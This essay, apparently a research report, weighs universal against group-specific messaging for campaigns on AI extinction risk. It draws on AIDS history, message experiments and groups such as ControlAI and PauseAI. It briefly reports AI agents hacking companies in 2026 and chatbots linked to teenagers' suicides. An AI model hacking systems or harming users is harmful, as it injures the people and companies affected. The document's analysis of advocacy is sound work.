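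Pharmaceutical companies spent a decade developing the drugs that finally controlled the virus in 1996, and one company screened more than 100,000 chemicals. Activists did not discover the drugs, but several thousand seriously ill patients received them early under an FDA programme of the kind ACT UP had demanded. Some of those patients might otherwise have died before the drugs were approved.

In an HIV prevention programme in Eugene, Oregon, leaders among local gay men spent eight months demonstrating and encouraging safer sex, and unprotected anal sex among young gay men fell by 27%. The result comes from one town, and it does not show whether the same advice from other people would have had the same effect.

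Involving affected groups probably had its greatest effect on the price of treatment. In *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), UNAIDS director Winnie Byanyima says that 32.1 million people are now on treatment because people with HIV, activists and communities challenged drug companies' monopolies and demanded medicines for everyone. UNAIDS works closely with these groups and is likely to think well of them. Manufacturers of cheap generic drugs and foreign donors also deserve credit. Community organisations were among the first to lose money when international funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025.

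### Who catches HIV now

According to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026), about 1.2 million people caught HIV in 2025, down from 2.1 million in 2010. The risk is 34 times higher for people who inject drugs than for adults in general, 18 times higher for gay men and other men who have sex with men, and 17 times higher for sex workers and for transgender women.

These groups, together with prisoners and the sexual partners of all these people, accounted for 49% of new infections in 2024, the latest year with such figures. But UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) reports that their share was about two-thirds outside sub-Saharan Africa and 26% within it. A message that anyone can get HIV is therefore much closer to the truth in sub-Saharan Africa than it was in the United States in 1987.

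Even there the risk is far from equal, so an advertisement telling all Africans that they were equally at risk would also mislead them. Women and girls account for six in ten new infections in the region, and young women aged 15 to 24 catch HIV at three to four times the rate of men their age. About 160,000 of these young women were infected in 2025, more than an eighth of all new infections worldwide.

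### How the AI message differs

The CDC misled viewers about their chances of catching HIV by telling them truthfully who could catch it and letting them draw a false conclusion about who was likely to. If AI extinction is as likely and as complete as campaigners think, extinction-risk campaigns do not make that mistake. A content moderator in Nairobi and an investor in San Francisco would have the same chance of dying from it, so a campaign that said so would not conceal a group in greater danger.

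If the catastrophe spared some people, telling everyone they were at risk would probably hide differences in risk, much as it did with AIDS. If extinction were much less likely than campaigners believe, their message would exaggerate the danger for everyone equally. That mistake would differ from the CDC's, but Annas's warning about lost trust would still apply.

A message that everyone is at risk can be accurate and still divert money, so claims that it does need separate evidence. In the AIDS case, governments raised money for one disease and spent much of it on people who were unlikely to catch it. Money for preventing extinction can't be misdirected this way, because everyone shares the risk. The complaint about AI is that extinction risk and present harms compete for the same funds and officials' time.

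Silva counted conference papers, so the results don't show whether this happens in government. A study modelled on the Californian one could measure what share of a public budget for AI risks reaches people AI has already harmed, and compare that share before and after officials began to talk about extinction.

People harmed by present AI could get a smaller share of funding and still receive more money. If extinction warnings doubled the total budget, they would gain as long as their share fell by less than half. They would be worse off if the budget stayed the same and extinction work took part of it. Campaigners who ask for public money could reduce that danger by requesting a protected share for present harms at the outset, since California struggled to move money once other organisations relied on it.

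AIDS prevention also had an advantage that AI campaigns may lack. Kahn argued that preventing infections in high-risk groups would almost certainly protect everyone else, by reducing the number of people who could pass on the virus. Work on wrongful arrests or deepfakes would protect everyone from extinction only if extinction came by Kasirzadeh's accumulative route. Otherwise, that work and work on extinction risk have to compete for money on their separate merits.

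## Experiments on universal and group-specific messages

The officials who told Americans that "AIDS affects us all" relied on little more than focus groups. A campaign can now test its wording more rigorously by showing people different messages at random and comparing what they think or do afterwards. In two tests of messages about AI, extinction came last among the harms researchers compared.

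An organiser who wants a campaign's message to centre the people AI harms most needs to know what effect naming them has. Researchers can test this by describing the same harm in two ways, naming the people who suffer most in one version and nobody in particular in the other. Comparing harms can show that lost jobs move people more than extinction does, and comparing audiences can show that women are more worried than men, but neither shows the effect of naming a group. The AI experiments mainly compare harms, so most of the evidence on naming comes from other subjects.

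### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms AI might cause, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

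The top harm scores exactly 100, so the index presumably measures each harm against the strongest one. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean that it had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm. It does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and the scores do not give the absolute size of either effect. If reading about the environment made people seven percentage points more likely to sign a petition, a score of 14 would correspond to one point. If it made them only two points more likely, the whole gap between the top and the bottom of the index would be less than two points.

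In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek grants, Social Change Lab planned to test eight versions of the experiment and measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. If the trial kept to eight versions, about 430 people saw each one. With groups of that size, if two equally good messages each led a quarter of readers to sign, chance alone would produce a gap of about six points or more about one time in 20. The trial is therefore better at telling a very strong message from a very weak one than at ranking those in the middle.

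Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States over two days in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 randomly drawn sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons were in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

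This kind of forced choice is good for ranking messages because respondents can't call all of them compelling. But it doesn't show how persuasive the messages are, since some theme has to finish first and another last even if all 18 messages are persuasive or none would get anyone to sign anything. The three messages about extinction are also a small sample of what a campaigner could write on the subject. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

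The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Environmental damage and weapons of mass destruction also threaten large numbers of people of every kind, and both did better than extinction, so neither test suggests that extinction does badly because it threatens everyone. Of the six American themes, inequality is probably the closest to what organisers mean by "the most affected", and it was among the weaker ones.

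Trippenbach and colleagues offer three other reasons, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The avoidance of death is the least convincing explanation. It should have made the messages about weapons fail too, and people in focus groups on the children theme kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide and whose parents then sued chatbot companies.

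Lack of experience fits the results better. The same explanation could account for the huge crowds that the Nuclear Freeze drew with a message about universal death. The authors point out that by 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of their own cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more effective as people see AI do dangerous things.

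A ranking of messages from 2025 or early 2026 could already be out of date. Both tests took place before September 2026, when PauseAI's sign-ups surged after AI agents had hacked companies. However, the surge was not an experiment, and the people who joined may be very unlike the rest of the public.

### Concern and action

People can be very worried about a harm without being willing to act on it. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported in March 2026 that Social Change Lab had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But the environment ranked first on Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act.

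Jobs show a similar gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has two authors from the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 57% were concerned about what AI would do to employment. But in focus groups, people rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may be why job loss did so well when Americans picked compelling messages but only moderately well when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, although the two tests also differ in country and method.

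*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides more general evidence from two experiments with 14,779 people. AI chatbots tried to change participants' opinions on some questions and their behaviour on others. The conversations raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a slogan on a placard, which is very different from a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated, so the message that changes the most minds may not be the one that leads the most people to act.

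Asking people which message would move them may be no better. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with Extinction Rebellion UK on a randomised trial of Facebook adverts that reached more than 350,000 people in three cities. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, adverts that urged people to act and showed the effects of climate change did best. The results varied between cities, and clicking on an advert takes much less commitment than attending a meeting. Even so, the trial is a reason to be careful with the American test, in which people also judged messages rather than responding to them.

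### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of extinction-risk campaigns believe the campaigns divert attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about that risk, but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* lists job loss, bias and disinformation as examples of present harms.

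This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing extinction makes them worry less about other things. Concern about present harms started high enough to fall a long way, and with this many participants a large drop would have been hard to miss.

The questionnaire results do not show what happens to funding or law. Respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk, but a minister with £100 million for AI risks can spend more on one only by spending less on another. After reading about extinction, someone might want more of the money spent on preventing it, even if their concern about biased algorithms had not changed. Researchers could test this by asking participants to divide a fixed sum between the two. That would measure only what the public wants, whereas California's AIDS spending also depended on who applied for grants.

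The experiments also don't test one way distraction could happen. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have no room that day for one about a wrongful arrest, and readers won't worry about a story they never see. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so stories did not have to compete for space. Their participants also read the headlines in a single sitting, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage.

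### Who worries and who acts

Surveys of who is most worried about AI do not show which group to recruit, though campaigners often cite them as if they did. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in Seismic's survey, women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. They suggest that well-off people trust AI because they trust the system it belongs to, which has worked for them.

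In a British survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity (Simperl, 2026, *More fear than hope*). Among university students, the figures were about six in ten men and four in ten women. Men were more hopeful in both groups, but most men in the general survey did not call AI positive.

These surveys measure concern, but the most concerned people are not always the most active. Seismic asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements and used the answers to sort them into 20 segments. It then identified five segments that were more likely than most people to take civic action and were either unusually worried about some aspect of AI or saw their own jobs as exposed to it.

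One segment, which Seismic calls World Guardians, represents about 31 million people in the five countries. They are fairly affluent and slightly older than average, they vote and sign petitions, and they think their own jobs are reasonably safe. They are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Another segment, Tech-Positive Urbanites, consists largely of well-educated white-collar workers. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they go to protests far more than most people.

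The urbanites fit Alex McCoy's prediction that the most affected people will fight hardest, at least if being affected means expecting to lose your job. The guardians do not, because they are active on behalf of other people. Neither segment looks much like the content moderators and struggling first-generation graduates on Celia Ford's list. But Seismic chose these segments partly because they were already active, so the survey cannot show that worry about AI makes anyone protest. It also cannot show that poorer people would stay away if a campaign made it easy to take part.

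The American message test also hints that people respond to more than self-interest. People over 65 with adult children were among those who responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and messages about children were the second favourite among people without children. The CDC based its AIDS campaign on the assumption that people care mainly about dangers to themselves. That may be true of many people, but a campaign about chatbots and teenagers evidently appeals to other age groups too.

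### Naming a victim

A message can focus on a group as small as one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared several stories about AI and found that the most compelling one featured an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. However, this story was invented and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports. A nerve agent is also more frightening than most AI news, so the identifiable victim may not be why the story was the most compelling.

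Psychologists have studied the effect of identifiable victims for decades, mostly in charity appeals. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying a victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in how people responded. The effect was larger when the victim was a poor child shown in a photograph.

A story about one person may not draw attention to a group. A parent who reads about Adam Raine may think mostly of their own child. Other readers may conclude that such deaths are more common than they are, because vivid examples come to mind easily. Either reaction could help a campaign for safer chatbots, even if no one has thought about which children are most at risk.

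The children theme in the American test names a group, and it did well. But its messages also described a different harm from the others, so it is impossible to tell whether the group or the harm made them compelling. In Britain, damage to relationships scored only 38 on Social Change Lab's index. If mentioning children would have raised that score, the group matters. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same harm, such as dependence on a chatbot, once as a danger to children and once as a danger to people in general.

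### Naming the most affected group

Researchers outside AI have done something closer to this. *Highlighting COVID-19 Racial Disparities Can Reduce Support for Safety Precautions Among White U.S. Residents* (Skinner-Dorkenoo et al., 2022) reports two studies run in the autumn of 2020, before vaccines were available. In a survey of 498 white Americans, those who thought the disease hit other races much harder were less afraid of it, and less fearful people supported precautions less. People's general outlook could have explained these links, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 1,505 white Americans. Reading about the long-standing inequalities behind the racial gap made people less afraid of the disease, less supportive of precautions and less sympathetic towards people who were vulnerable to it.

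The account of unfair causes did not increase sympathy, though an organiser might have expected it to. This is probably because white readers who learned that others were in more danger concluded that they themselves were in less. The CDC had worried about the same reaction to AIDS. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasted, and it concerned a disease that already divided Americans politically. It also measured only white people, so it does not show whether the same information made Black or Latino readers more determined to act.

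Readers cannot take comfort from belonging to a safer group if nobody would survive, but they could well do so when the harms are present ones. Telling white people that most of those wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition are Black is accurate, but it also implies that they themselves are unlikely to be arrested. An extinction campaign that spent much of its time on such harms might lead some listeners to think that AI in general is dangerous mainly to others.

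English and Kalla (2021), in *Racial Equality Frames and Public Policy Support*, described progressive policies such as a higher minimum wage to about 5,000 Americans and varied the argument for them. Some people read that a policy would advance racial justice, some read that it would help people economically, some read both arguments, and some read a neutral description. The economic argument, which English and Kalla call a class frame, won the most support across racial and political groups. They concluded that the racial argument reduced support. Adding it to the economic argument lowered support among Republicans but not among Democrats.

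The class frame in this experiment also names a group, working people, but most Americans can imagine themselves belonging to it. Support seems to have depended on whether readers thought the policy was for people like them, so the experiment doesn't show that universal messages work better than messages about groups. It measured support right after people read about the policies, without the opposing arguments they would hear in a real campaign.

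*Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) is more encouraging for broad campaigns. The researchers showed Americans packages of policies and asked which they preferred, varying the contents at random to estimate how much each item added to a package's appeal. Climate policies became more popular when they came with affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a guaranteed job, and the gains were particularly large among people of colour.

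This supports Extinction Rebellion US against XR America less than it first appears to, because the packages offered things that people of any race could use. Unlike XR US's fourth demand, they did not include reparations or give particular groups the lead. Jonathan Logan's Nebraska farmer might have welcomed a guaranteed job but refused to march for reparations. The racial argument in English and Kalla's experiment is closer to the wording of the fourth demand, and it lost support.

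The packages' popularity also doesn't prove that people came to care more about the climate. Some may simply have liked the minimum wage enough to accept a carbon policy with it. An AI campaign that combined a pause with help for people who lose their jobs could gain support in the same way, and politicians could then pass only the popular part.

The three sets of findings are compatible because the researchers changed different things. White readers in the COVID-19 study received information that made their own danger look smaller. English and Kalla kept the danger and the policy the same but changed the description of who would benefit. Bergquist and colleagues changed the policy by adding benefits that many people wanted. A campaign can therefore ask for things that would help the most affected people without making them the subject of its publicity.

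How many people a message wins or loses also depends on the size of the group it names. Suppose that naming a group raises support among its members and lowers it among everyone else. If the group's share of the population is *s*, average support rises only if the members' gain, divided by everyone else's loss, is greater than

(1 − *s*) / *s*.

For women, who are half the population, the gain within the group only has to be larger than the loss among everyone else. For a group that makes up a seventh of the population, as Black Americans roughly do, it has to be more than six times as large. Whatever each group deserves, a message about women's jobs and a message about racist algorithms could therefore have opposite effects on total support even if the people they name respond in the same way.

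### What a direct test for AI would need

None of the AI experiments measured this trade-off. A test could use the International Labour Organization's finding that AI threatens a larger share of women's jobs than men's. One message would warn that AI may replace office workers, and another that it may replace women in office jobs first. Researchers would then count how many women and men signed a petition after reading each message.

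The test would have to be large. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tested the ten best-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points. If about a quarter of readers signed, and the signing rates for the two AI messages differed by four points, researchers would need around 1,800 readers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a two-point difference, they would need about 7,400 per message. Testing whether women and men respond differently would take several times as many readers.

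Even then, the experiments would measure the general public, while campaigns depend on people who are far from typical. One experienced organiser who joins because of a demand for justice, as Cherri Foytlin did, may help a young movement more than hundreds of people who sign a petition. If naming a group reduced the share of readers who sign from 25% to 24% but doubled the share who go on to organise, from one in 1,000 to two, a campaign facing a referendum should probably avoid that message, but one short of organisers might welcome it. With 7,400 readers for each message, researchers would expect about seven future organisers among those who read the universal message and fifteen among those who read the group-specific one, a difference too small to rule out luck.

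## Breadth and focus in campaigns against AI extinction risk

A campaign can learn from an experiment which message wins the most signatures, but not what to do about supporters who want different things. By late 2026, campaigners against extinction risk were trying four approaches. ControlAI persuades politicians directly and needs few members. PauseAI accepts members with any grievance about AI, but tries to focus its public messaging on extinction. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, unites people behind one demand and lets them give their own reasons for it. Alex McCoy and John Sherman, a former video producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, want campaigns to start with jobs, children and data centres.

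### Persuading officials

ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence. Its staff choose the demand, and they and eminent supporters do most of the talking. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and that more than 125 lawmakers in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign. The British supporters are about 9% of Parliament's members, and a team of three won over the first hundred or so.

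The narrow message probably helps, because a politician who signs does not have to take a position on data centres, racism or the power of billionaires. ControlAI also helps tens of thousands of people write to their representatives, and it partly credits those letters for its support in Parliament. But the letter-writers do not choose what the campaign asks for.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, in a letter that ControlAI published. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 of the signatories were former ministers, and that they ranged from John McDonnell of the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The government replied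 that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to propose a law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported that he gave this warning on 30 November. His office announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a compact on human oversight and independent checks, though not a ban. ControlAI can claim some credit for this, but it also followed an autumn of news about AI agents hacking companies.

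### One message and a mixed membership

PauseAI has far less money. It spent under $600,000 between 2023 and the middle of 2026. By then it had groups in more than 15 countries and enough cash to last until October. Its leaders see their work as a complement to ControlAI's. At a conference they held in the European Parliament in February 2026, a member told them that she agreed but needed more public support. They concluded that politicians who already believe the briefings will not act until voters reward them for it.

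A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The proportion may be different in other countries. The branch welcomes these members, but keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back.

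The organisation is structured to keep its message consistent. An international team maintains the shared positions and can withdraw a national group's right to use the name. National groups can add to those positions but not contradict them. Someone who joins because of a data centre therefore adds to the group's numbers without changing its demand. That is fair if the group explains this when people join. If it doesn't, half the members could reasonably feel that the campaign is using them.

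Keeping to the message has proved harder at protests. One person who attended PauseAI's joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI has said that people who came because of present harms converged on a pause "of their own accord" at an assembly after the march. The same person disputes this, recalling that the organisers had agreed on the pause beforehand and that nobody at the assembly seemed to change their mind. The march is therefore uncertain evidence that joint protests lead people worried about jobs to worry about extinction.

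By November the British branch was focusing on AI extinction risk again. Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) describes placards at that month's march, one of which called AI the stupidest way to die. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the turnout at around 1,000, the higher of the published estimates, compared with about 300 in February. That was still far fewer than the tens of thousands who, as Foot reported, had signed up in September. If 20,000 people signed up and all the marchers were among them, one in 20 marched.

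PauseAI has not won a pause anywhere. Its clearest result may be that the British government's AI Security Institute got early access to a Google model. In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by 60 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The press coverage established that the company had not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have caused the change, though Google might have granted access anyway.

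### One demand for different reasons

PauseAI US calls itself a big tent. Its members include artists who object to the use of their work, actors who want control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and people who worry that AI systems might suffer. Most of its leaders fear extinction above all. They argue that people working on present harms and people working on extinction have little reason to feud, because a pause would help with both.

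A pause would help these members to very different degrees. Someone who expects the next generation of AI to take their job would benefit immediately. A woman whose classmates have made sexual deepfakes of her would benefit much less, because a halt to training would leave the software that makes them in use. A moderator in Nairobi might see no change. The most honest argument such a coalition can make for a pause is therefore about harms that get worse as AI becomes more capable, and members who face other harms would need a second demand.

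The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has the broadest coalition so far. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introduction lists several dangers, including extinction and the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity, so a signatory could have any of them in mind. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025.

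The institute wrote the demand without having to negotiate it with the groups AI harms most. The condition about public support would give those groups a say along with everyone else if it were taken seriously, but the statement does not define that support or explain how to measure it. This vagueness is part of why Bannon and Rice could both sign, and signing also required very little of them.

A criminal ban on superintelligence has to specify which systems it covers, and people who agree on the word may disagree about that. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, according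 to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Irreplaceable, which called the American walkout of 20 October 2026, also gave many reasons for one demand, "Freeze AI Now". Its call named 18 partner organisations and urged people not to sacrifice their jobs, neighbourhoods, privacy or lives for the industry's profits. For evidence that lives were at risk, it relied mostly on people from the AI companies, quoting researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who think AI might kill everyone. It therefore had credible witnesses to extinction risk without asking nurses or climate activists to become experts on it.

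KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable, which launched only that August. There were rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If that was typical, about 1,200 people took part across the country. The call for the walkout cited as its model the Nuclear Freeze, which drew up to a million marchers in New York alone. Eighteen organisations can endorse a demand within a few weeks, but persuading their members to leave work for it takes longer.

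### Starting with jobs, children and data centres

Sherman's main fear is extinction, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, one child spends hours with a chatbot, and another wants to leave college and work in construction. Sherman would start with whichever of these concerns the family already talks about, and would prefer that a neighbour, rather than an AI researcher, speak to them.

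McCoy believes that people worried about AI safety can never match the industry's money and influence alone, so they need allies who bring votes, strikes or buying power. These allies would set many of the demands and do much of the speaking. This approach comes closest to what organisers mean by centring the most affected, although neither man's case depends on those people having a moral claim to lead.

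The fight over data centres shows how strong such allies can be. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centre projects, over twice as many as at the start of the year. By campaigners' figures, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In a small Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures ended a project. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their community.

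No extinction-risk campaign has affected the industry's plans on that scale. But the residents were mostly worried about water, electricity bills and noise, and extinction campaigners had little to do with their opposition. Delayed projects may also still go ahead. The figures are good evidence that local opposition can impose costs on AI companies, as McCoy believes, but not that the opponents would stay for a campaign about superintelligence.

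Two marches in London allow a rough comparison of the two messages. According to Mills, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug jointly organised the march of 5 December 2026. Pull the Plug's sign-up form listed misinformation, surveillance, data centres and harm to the environment but not extinction, though some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". Hundreds of people came, but PauseAI had drawn at least as many two weeks earlier, so leading with present harms did not produce a noticeably bigger crowd. This is a poor test, because these were different marches on different days and PauseAI may have benefited from its surge of publicity in September.

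Sherman hopes that people who join a campaign over a nearby harm will go on to larger ones. Something like this happened with online safety in Britain. Molly Russell died by suicide in 2017, aged 14, after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm on social media, and her father became a leading campaigner. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covered far more than such material, and the government has since moved to bring AI chatbots within it. But everything added to the law concerns what companies show or do to their users, and it still has no rule about training a system that might escape control. A campaign that starts with children and chatbots could win several good laws without ever addressing extinction risk.

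### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the people who want to prevent extinction should not build a popular movement. Transformer reports three of his reasons. The first is that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction, because few of its members joined because of it. The second is that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, do not necessarily make good policy. The third is that a clumsy movement could damage the field's best assets, which are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

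McCoy calls this "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass some law on AI whatever the field does, and that organised groups will decide what it contains. If people worried about extinction are not among those groups, the law will leave out their concerns.

Leicht and McCoy could both be right, because they are talking about different probabilities. Leicht is concerned with the chance that a measure against extinction survives the bargaining, and McCoy with the chance that the campaign has enough power to shape the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow campaign has a 5% chance of gaining that power and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the measure into the law. Its overall chance is 4.5%. A broad campaign has a 40% chance of gaining the power, but only a 10% chance that the measure survives, so its overall chance is 4%. If it could raise that 10% to 15%, its overall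 chance would be 6%, making it the better choice. A coalition's ability to protect its least popular demand can therefore matter more than its size.

Campaigners can also avoid some of the bargaining by asking for separate laws. In 2025 California passed its law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, a law on catastrophic risks from AI. The second law requires the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage these risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The two sets of rules did not have to compete for space in a single bill. Lawmakers did settle for a weaker law on catastrophic risk than the one they had passed the year before, which would have required safety testing and which the governor vetoed.

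Governments sometimes act on advanced AI without pressure from a popular movement, which counts against McCoy's argument. In June 2026, for example, the American Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. But the decision lasted less than three weeks, and the models were back on 1 July. PauseAI's leaders argue that officials can reverse a decision as quickly as they make it when no organised public is defending it.

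The British government's position also gives McCoy some support. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found ministers struggling that October to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. While a government is still deciding which risks to address, both the companies' lobbyists and groups campaigning about particular risks have an unusually good opportunity to influence it.

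Leicht's worry about credibility has some basis in Sherman's own career. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" was to burn the AI companies down. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a young man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but an open organisation cannot vet everyone who posts in its forum the way a small team of lobbyists can vet its staff.

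These incidents do not show that quiet lobbying is safer overall. Frightening people about extinction without giving them anything to do could also lead to violence, and a group that trains volunteers to write to their representatives gives them an alternative. Leicht himself accepts that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everybody else, and told Transformer he had no solution to it. If insiders never try to close that gap, they can't count on the public's vague support when companies start spending money against a particular bill.

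### Losing conservatives

A campaign that leads with present harms can also become a left-wing campaign. Some campaigners warn that once AI safety becomes associated with one party, the other will turn against it, as happened with climate change in the United States. McCoy sounds rather like Sanders when he blames unaccountable billionaires. Most of Irreplaceable's partners, such as the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, are progressive groups. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) presented the Sanders and Casar bill as a cause supported by the party's left, and Sanders urged candidates to start talking about it before the midterm elections.

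Most bills in the United States Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and neither party has had 60 senators since early 2010. A federal pause would therefore need conservative votes. Progressive language is less of a handicap in a state that one party controls, and may even help there. This makes the case against progressive language much stronger for extinction campaigners, who need national and international rules, than for people who want California to regulate chatbots.

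Many conservatives already have their own reasons to be wary of AI companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Fears about children, jobs and the power of large technology companies are common in both parties, so the subjects McCoy raises do not in themselves alienate conservatives. He works for Humans First, whose chair once led a Tea Party group. Campaigns risk losing conservative support when they add positions that conservatives reject, or describe shared concerns in words that suggest the campaign is for someone else. Extinction Rebellion's American split began with a similar worry, but opponents of its fourth demand could cite only a hypothetical farmer, while AI campaigners can cite Bannon's signature as evidence of conservative support.

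Keeping conservatives in a campaign may mean leaving out people whom organisers want to centre. Pull The Plug's form names trans people among the people AI harms most, and many American conservatives would not join a march that endorsed that statement. A campaign could still oppose the surveillance or biased software that hurts trans people, since those also harm others. But it would have to decide whether to name trans people, and if it didn't, its trans members could fairly ask why.

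### When a data centre ban divides the allies

Suppose a company wants to build a large data centre outside a town to train its next model. Residents object to the data centre's noise and its demand for water and power. Campaigners against AI extinction risk join them because they want to stop the training. Both groups support a local ban, and when the county passes it, the residents have won everything they asked for.

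The company then builds in another state, where power is cheap and the county wants the tax revenue. A model can be trained far from its users, so the new site serves equally well. The model arrives perhaps six months late, or on time if the company has spare capacity elsewhere. The extinction campaigners have gained a short delay at best, and the noise has moved to a different town. If that town is poorer or has less political influence, the ban has shifted the harm to people less able to resist it.

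The alliance could break up even sooner if the company offered to pay for new power lines, recycle its cooling water and build further from the houses. Residents could reasonably accept, and extinction campaigners who asked them to refuse would be asking them to give up a real improvement for somebody else's cause. Campaigners could also win a pause on training more advanced models without helping the residents, because the company could still build the data centre to run the models it already has.

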